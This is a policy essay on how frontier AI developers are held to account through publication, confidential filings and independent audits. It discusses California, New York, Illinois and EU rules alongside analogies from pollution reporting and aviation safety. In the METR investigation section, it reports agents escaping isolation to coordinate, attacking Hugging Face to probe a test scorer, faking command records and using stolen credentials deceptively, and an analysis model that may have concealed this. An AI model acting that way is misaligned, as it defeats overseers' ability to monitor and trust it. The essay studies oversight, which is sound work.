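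Transparency reports and frameworks go directly to the public, so California would probably have to defend the requirement to publish them as a rule about commercial speech or plain facts. "The model scored 57" is a fact about a product, but "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" is a judgement of a kind people disagree about strongly. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, which meant taking positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that its danger thresholds are like those definitions. California could answer that thresholds are technical, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for disclosure than helping people choose a chatbot.

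Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the similar law in Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, thinks the state will probably win, but warns that repeated requests to suspend such laws could make them stop and start unpredictably. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue than the lenient test California wants. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about commercial products, although the institute exists to defend free speech.

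A Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits. If xAI won, a company could for a time be free to withhold its frameworks and transparency reports under California law but still have to publish them under New York law.

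## Does publication or confidential reporting do more to expose errors and change conduct?

Suppose another developer gives its new model 100 multiple-choice questions on laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, each with five possible answers. The testers leave the model's refusal training in place and allow one attempt per question, without a search tool. The model refuses 60 questions and gets 20 of the other 40 right, so the developer records a score of 20%, well below the 50% danger threshold in its framework. With better elicitation, the model would have scored 60%. (All these numbers are invented.) Nobody at the company has lied or knows about the mistake.

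In California and New York, the public might read only that the model "remained below our threshold for biological risk". The company believes this, and the sentence gives readers no reason to doubt it. If the company also published the score and the question format, a specialist might notice that the model's 20% is what pure guessing would earn, an odd result for a model that does well on other science tests. Cal OES and DIGIT receive no fuller account of this test unless it is part of an assessment of internal use, and even then they get a summary.

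If the developer had signed the EU code, the AI Office would receive the elicitation method and at least five random samples of the model's answers. Since the model refused 60% of the questions, five samples would have about a 99% chance of including at least one refusal. An official who read them would very probably see the problem, though perhaps only after the model's release. European readers would see a short summary reporting a low risk.

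China's content tests don't cover this question, so a filing there would neither contain nor correct the error. UK AISI could find the error by testing the model with its own methods, if the developer gave it access. The developer would then learn of the 60% figure, and so would the public if the institute chose to publish it.

To catch an error, a reader needs enough detail and has to read it carefully. Suppose 50 outside specialists read a detailed system card, and each has an independent 3% chance of spotting a flaw. The chance that at least one spots it is 78%, which may be better than the chance that one busy official with the complete file would. But if the card leaves out the method, each specialist's chance falls to almost nothing, and all 50 will probably miss the flaw. Much of the disagreement about publicity is over whether it is more likely that public readers will get too little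 detail or that nobody will read the full confidential file closely.

### The case for publication

A little more detail would let outsiders catch this error. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks developers to report each score with its metric and prompting method. In the example, "one attempt, no tools, refusal training on" would make a specialist suspicious. Without such details, readers mostly have to trust the company. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

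Publication also spreads the correction. Any other companies making the same mistake could fix it after reading one public criticism. An official who found the mistake in a confidential report could warn them too, but would have to avoid revealing whose report it was.

Authorities that receive no filings can also act on public facts. After the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that, "based on facts already in the public record", the company may have broken state and federal laws (City & State PA, 2026). If OpenAI and Hugging Face had told only one agency about the attack, most of these attorneys general would have had no basis for the letter.

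One objection to publication is that companies write thin summaries. Supporters can answer that the law should specify the contents, as the EU code does for the confidential Model Report. That would help, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for collecting and comparing published evaluations, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of good testing. A company could fill in every field about a bad test. Still, a complete account of the test in the example would mention the 60 refusals, which would make the bad test easier to recognise. The warning matters more for readers who check only whether every field is filled in.

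The outsiders who do this work are also often small organisations with little money. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, and on the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest connected with its lawsuit against Elon Musk. Whatever the motive, a group that criticises a developer may have to pay lawyers to answer such demands, which will presumably deter some potential critics.

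### The case for confidentiality

A company may be franker with an agency that keeps its report private than with the public, because customers, journalists and people who might sue it can read what it publishes. California's lawsuit offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. According to the state, OpenAI reported roughly three times as many losses of control to the Attorney General as it had reported publicly.

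I'm cautious about this comparison, though, if only because the Attorney General was investigating with subpoenas rather than waiting for a routine filing.

He also complained that the answers were thin. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Confidential reporting probably makes a company candid only if the company expects follow-up questions.

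An agency can also read material that nobody should publish, such as transcripts with hazardous answers, and it may know things the developer doesn't. Third Way, an American think tank, argues for government vetting of models partly because some agencies have classified information that could bear on whether a release is safe. For example, an agency might know which laboratory step a real weapons programme had failed at, and therefore which ten of the 100 questions matter most. It could tell those of the developer's staff who have security clearance, but the developer couldn't publish the explanation in a system card.

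Secrecy also gives companies time to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it fixed some of those that UK AISI had reported to it privately. Publishing them immediately would have shown attackers methods that worked. But this justifies secrecy only until the vulnerabilities are fixed. Security researchers often wait for a fix before publishing, and AI testers could do the same with many of their findings.

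Filing a confidential report doesn't guarantee that anyone will study it. If the AI Office's small staff miss a mistake in a Model Report, no outside reader can catch it. An agency could partly address this problem by publishing how many reports it read in full and how many it sent back with questions, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

Officials may also be too close to the industry, since the same few experts advise governments, test models and work for developers. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose that one writer of the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 has since moved to Anthropic and one of the study's advisers to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's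 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A regulator with legal powers depends less on the companies' goodwill than METR does, but if its files are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was lenient.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Economists have studied the related question of when sellers will reveal what they know about their products. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed that under certain conditions sellers reveal everything without a law requiring it.

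Suppose customers would pay $90 million for a model they knew was safe, $60 million for a middling one and $30 million for a dangerous one, and that the three kinds are equally common. If no developer published test results, customers would pay the average, $60 million. The developer of a safe model would then publish its results to get $90 million. Customers would know that the remaining models were middling or dangerous, and would pay $45 million for them. The developer of a middling model would then publish too, to get $60 million. Only developers of dangerous models would still withhold their results, so customers would assume that any model without published results was dangerous.

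This assumes that developers already know how safe their models are. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite considered a seller that must test its product to learn its quality, and whose customers can't see whether it has tested. In this example, the test costs $6 million. The table uses the same three prices.

| Situation | What the developer does | Average income after testing costs | What customers learn |
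|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires it to publish any test it runs | Doesn't test | $60 million | Nothing |
| No such law, and customers still pay $60 million for a silent developer's model | Tests, and publishes only a "safe" result | $64 million | Good results only |
| No such law, and customers treat silence as bad news | Tests and publishes | $54 million | Everything |

In the first row, testing would bring in $60 million on average and cost $6 million, so the developer does better by not testing. Customers believe that it hasn't tested, because it would have had to publish the result. In the second row, the developer gets $90 million a third of the time and $60 million otherwise, an average of $70 million before the cost of the test. But if customers know that developers can test and withhold poor results, they won't trust silence for long, and the second row turns into the third. Customers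 therefore learn more without a legal duty to publish than with one.

Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) models sellers who face different costs of getting information. Some sellers stay silent because they have no information, and buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who are withholding bad results. A duty to disclose makes testing less attractive because sellers must reveal whatever they find. Shavell still favoured the duty for sellers, because in his model those who can withhold bad results spend too much looking for good ones.

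Only some of these assumptions fit AI developers. Customers do know that the largest companies test for dangerous capabilities, because the companies say so in their frameworks. But customers can't easily check a published score, and many may not be suspicious enough when a company doesn't publish its results. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which people with unfavourable information often withheld it, and the people they withheld it from weren't sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

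The assumption that customers will pay more for a safer model fits frontier AI worst. A bank that buys a coding assistant suffers no particular loss if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. It might even prefer the model with the alarming score, because a model that is good at biology or hacking is probably good at other things. Potential victims would benefit most from the test, but they aren't part of the sale. Market pressure to disclose is therefore weaker than in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, and Shavell's reason for thinking that sellers test too much may not apply either.

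Large developers also can't skip testing, since California requires them to follow their own frameworks and the EU code requires signatories to evaluate their models, but they can still choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose a weak test costs $1 million and a thorough one $3 million, and a score above the threshold would force the developer to spend $20 million on safeguards. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a thorough test would cross the threshold, that test has an expected cost of $13 million. Having to publish the score doesn't make the thorough test more attractive, but having to publish the elicitation method as well might, because readers could then discount a low score from a weak test. A law should therefore require developers to report their testing effort along with the result, whether the report goes to the public or to an agency.

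### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one thing a company could disclose about how it builds, tests or distributes its main model. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that were in both editions mostly scored lower too. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the results, and OpenAI lost 14 points. The new indicators could explain some of these drops, but not why some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before, as AI21 Labs did with the computing power it used for training.

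Companies reported many dangerous-capability evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score reflects memorization.

The Index also gives some evidence about whether publicity changes conduct. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and discussed the scores with them, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. That is a large response to a ranking with no legal force, but the improvement didn't last, at least on the 2025 scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If customers assumed the worst about whatever a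 company left out, companies in the middle would be under more pressure to disclose more.

Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that didn't. This is weak evidence that the code works, because more open companies may have been more willing to sign, and the researchers had finished scoring by October 2025, only a few months after the code's final text appeared. California's SB 53 took effect after the scoring, so the Index can't show whether that law works.

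*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and required computing power, but over 80% omitted interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its answers. The sample included many kinds and sizes of model, so the results reflect general documentation habits better than the practices of the largest developers. Both studies measured what companies write, not how often readers found mistakes or what companies did about them.

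### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known attempt to hold a developer to its published framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI said in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, and that it was activating the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

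Within a week, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It said OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at the "High" level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it.

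The critics weren't satisfied. Calvin said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

A small group was able to make a specific allegation within days using two public documents, which it couldn't have done under a purely confidential system. But the documents weren't enough to settle the argument, because it depends partly on the results and quality of OpenAI's indirect tests. An official who could demand those results would have been better able to decide.

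No breach has been confirmed, either. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and its lawsuit in November didn't rely on SB 53. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* still lists the release as an example of a company evading its own rules, but that is one side's view of a disputed question.

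It is also unclear whether the criticism changed what OpenAI did. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models it used internally. Even if the February complaint had led to a thorough review of those safeguards, these experts still had doubts. Their doubts don't show that any missing safeguards caused the attack.

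### Factory pollution and aviation mistakes

AI disclosure laws are so new that the better evidence about their effects comes from other industries. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American factories above a certain size must report how much of each listed chemical they release each year, and the government publishes the figures by factory. The law that created the inventory didn't limit the releases.

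The first figures became public in 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, according to Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke (2000).

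Publicity alone doesn't explain the 45% fall. Congress tightened air-pollution law in 1990, and the government ran a separate voluntary programme to reduce toxic releases. Reported releases also fell more than actual releases. Factories stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount, and Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large reductions that factories reported.

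Even so, the share-price evidence suggests that publication probably had some real effect. Every factory reported pounds of the same chemicals, so a local newspaper could print a ranking. AI transparency reports can't be ranked this way when one company reports "below our threshold" and another "within acceptable limits". The paper reductions are also a warning. A developer can get below its danger threshold by testing weakly, much as a factory can get below the reporting limit without polluting less. Testing of the same model by someone else would provide the check that air monitors provide for factories.

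The Aviation Safety Reporting System relies on confidential reports instead. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

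The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes identifying details, sends urgent warnings to the people who can act on them, and publishes reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

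NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month recently. These figures are good evidence that people will report their mistakes under these conditions, although growth in air traffic and easier electronic filing must account for part of the increase. They are much weaker evidence that the reports prevented accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment all contributed, and the effect of the reports is hard to separate from theirs.

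The confidential filing systems in California and New York share only some features of NASA's aviation safety reporting system. NASA keeps the reporter's name secret but publishes what happened, usually in enough detail for another pilot to learn from it, whereas Cal OES's yearly summary doesn't have to describe each incident. NASA also can't punish anyone, while Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Attorney General. NASA's reports come from individual pilots and air traffic controllers, but most AI filings come from companies, whose lawyers will have read them first.

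An AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system might let an engineer report a badly run test to a body without enforcement powers, which would then publish the lesson without naming the company. An engineer who noticed the 60 refusals could use it without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But there are so few developers that the body would have to leave out more detail than NASA does to keep the company anonymous.

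### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining publication with independent checks. Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise him after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024, and their team wrote the report.

Its principle is "trust but verify": developers know most about their models, so the law should get them to share what they know, and someone independent should check it.

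The reasoning rests largely on evidence from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking even though their own research had confirmed them, and the first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, according to the California report, while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence exists.

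They think policy should often give priority to public disclosure, since journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are frequently the first to identify harm and governments have limited resources. But they accept that some information may suit a narrower audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor.

The tobacco case supports verification more strongly than it supports publication by companies. Outside scientists established the link with cancer by studying smokers, and lawsuits later forced the companies to release internal documents. Outsiders can study a released AI model in a similar way, but they can't study one that a company uses only internally. Secrecy ended badly in both historical cases, so they can't show how often confidential oversight works. The California report gives pesticides as a more positive example, in which agencies assess toxicity studies and keep re-evaluating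 products as the science changes.

In their 2026 study, Ziosi and her co-authors present SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may produce bad rules but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. The law is supposed to produce evidence about the risks that lawmakers can use to write better rules. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this study and the California report, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the report and the Transparency Index. The three works agree that developers disclose too little, but they shouldn't count as three independent opinions because their authors overlap.

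The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

That objection seems right for the developer that recorded 20%. The developer believes its public summary, no employee has noticed anything to report, and the Attorney General has no reason to be suspicious. SB 53 gets the company to share its result, but nothing in the law leads anyone to repeat the test. The independent testing that Newsom's panel recommended could fill this gap. An auditor with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a search tool and enough time could find the 60% without the developer having to publish any test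 questions.

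## Can outside evaluators see what the public cannot and vouch for it?

Outside review falls between publication and confidential filing. An independent party reads the full evidence and reports its conclusions to the public, a regulator or both. For example, an auditor who discovered that the developer's model scored 60% rather than 20% could report it in one sentence.

Readers can't check such a conclusion themselves, so they have to judge how the review was arranged. The developer could truthfully announce that "an independent laboratory reviewed our biology testing and raised no concerns" even if the laboratory had read only a two-page summary. The laboratory would have needed at least the transcripts to notice the 60 refusals.

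The laboratory might also have kept its doubts to itself because it wanted another contract. Or it might have agreed to check only whether the developer had followed its own framework, and honestly found nothing wrong. The right to publish matters too. If ten developers each hired a reviewer and could block publication, and four of the reviewers found serious mistakes, the public might see six favourable reviews and not know the other four existed.

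### Six days at OpenAI

An outside review of the July attack on Hugging Face met some of these conditions better than others. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

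The team's access improved over time. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts from the first set. On that last visit the team also learned that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work, not a stage in one of their projects, as the team had thought. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

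OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a high-level account of the review's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained over 100. In theory, OpenAI could have removed most of the findings. But METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the report. Readers therefore had assurance from an evaluator that had seen the missing passages, which California's redaction rule doesn't give them.

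The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, what fixes the company planned, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The report therefore couldn't have covered the more than 80 losses of control that, according to California, OpenAI later disclosed to the state. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including into the behaviour's causes in training, could take weeks or months.

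Even within this scope, the team had too much to read. Working 12 hours a day for all six days, the three investigators would have had about ten minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were longer than a shelf of novels. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack. METR said it couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

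The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the record of what some commands did. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. It also had to rely partly on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no evidence of redaction.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools "to supplement completely inadequate human time". TNW also objects that OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, supplied both the analysis model and about $400,000 in free credits to run it. METR took no other payment. The credits seem a smaller problem than the model, because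 METR had no obvious way to profit from them, while a biased analysis could have misled the investigators.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that a law could require companies to accept this after serious incidents. That would have removed OpenAI's control over the dates and redactions, but three people still wouldn't have had time to read 1,300 transcripts.

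### Who would see the evidence, and who would see the verdict

California, Illinois, the White House and the companies have each set out a form of outside review. The table covers laws, promises and one proposal.

| Arrangement | Status | Who sees the raw results | Who sees the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor, as far as the audit requires | The state; the public gets a summary and a redacted report |
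| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but developers don't have to hire anyone | An auditor, if the developer hires one | The developer, and anyone it chooses to tell |
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Proposal, November 2026 | Licensed verifiers | State regulators, without redactions |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promise, September 2026 | Evaluators working inside the company | Depends on the terms the company agrees with them |
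| White House accord | Voluntary promise, 29 September 2026 | An external auditor | Probably the company's board |

Of these, only Illinois requires an audit. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor will judge whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. The rest of the law resembles California's and New York's, including New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

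The developer that recorded 20% might well pass this audit. It published a framework, ran the test the framework called for and honestly summarised the result, so it arguably complied. An auditor could object if the framework had promised thorough elicitation, or might notice the refusals while examining the company's controls. But the law requires an audit of compliance, which an auditor could do competently without rerunning the biology test.

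Lawyers also disagree about what Illinois officials will receive. Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. Cooley writes that the developer must also give "the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, which suggests the full text. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the redacted report goes to both the public and the state. Illinois officials will be able to check the redactions only if Cooley is right. California and New York do not require anyone to check developers' redactions.

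California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but do not require audits. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Each audit report must state its scope, results and limitations, so readers could tell a cursory review from a thorough one. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, but the article mentions no duty to publish them or send them to the state.

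SB 813 adds a higher, optional tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each one must report to the state every year on its methods and any changes to its funding or application, but doesn't have to report what it found about any model. Californians could therefore learn how a verifier tests for biological risks without learning which models failed.

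Companies have one legal reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Earlier drafts went much further, and one would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have encouraged more companies to seek certification but also made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. Audits also carry a legal risk. Cooley warns that the findings could become evidence against the company, so a developer that suspects its tests are weak may prefer not to have an audit.

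The November proposal would close many of these gaps. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with Cal OES and the panel behind the 48-hour incident deadline. Licensed verifiers would turn state standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu news agency report. Random Length News adds that testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. A verifier could therefore find the 60% before release, or in a model the company used only internally. The public might still hear nothing unless the legislature also required the state or the verifier to publish a conclusion.

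The companies' promises could take effect sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could point out the 60 refusals on the day of the test, when the staff could still rerun it. But an evaluator who works alongside the staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation.

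The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The executives who met President Trump endorsed self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq (2026). If the auditor reports to the board committee, as a financial auditor would, directors may learn about mistakes that their staff missed or hid. The company could then change what it does without telling anyone outside it.

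### Paying the auditor and letting it back in

SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes its result can still hire a different verifier the next year. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the risk to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

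Pooled money wouldn't remove the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators, because evaluators also need companies to give them access. METR felt this pressure even though it took no fee for its OpenAI review. In a footnote to the report, it acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and its candour about the pressure is reassuring.

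The November proposal suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. Suppose three auditors are qualified to review the biology test, but only one would insist on reading the transcripts. A developer that chooses its own auditor could avoid that one every year. If the state chose at random, the strict auditor would get the job about one year in three, and the developer would have to prepare for it every year. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent enough. Assignment deals with both money and access, provided the law also specifies what access the company must give, since a company could otherwise show the strict auditor very little.

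More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and for companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. A group that softened its findings would then risk being contradicted by another. METR's review wouldn't have met the letter's standard, because OpenAI kept the final say over non-public information under the terms METR accepted in July, before the review began.

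Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. OpenAI's repeated invitations to METR partly support his view, since a company doing only the minimum might have stopped after the first two days. But a company with more to hide might never have invited METR at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, argues that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from staging tests just to reassure the public.

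### Finding enough reviewers

A proper check of the biology test would need a biologist to judge the questions, an engineer to draw out the model's abilities and someone to confirm that the company had supplied the right version of the model. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues extend the list to privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and recommend that auditors also examine the company's internal incentives, but few organisations can cover all of this.

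Independence rules further reduce the supply of auditors. Under AB 1405, an audit firm can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The rule is sensible, but the people it excludes may be among the few who know where that company's tests are weak. Yearly audits in Illinois and continuous verification in California would compete for the same specialists. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

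The EU has gathered some of this expertise in a public body, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts established on 1 June 2026, according to TNW. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a specific risk from a model, which opens the way to a formal investigation. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The panel therefore doesn't need a company's invitation, as METR did, but 60 experts with other jobs couldn't audit every leading model each year.
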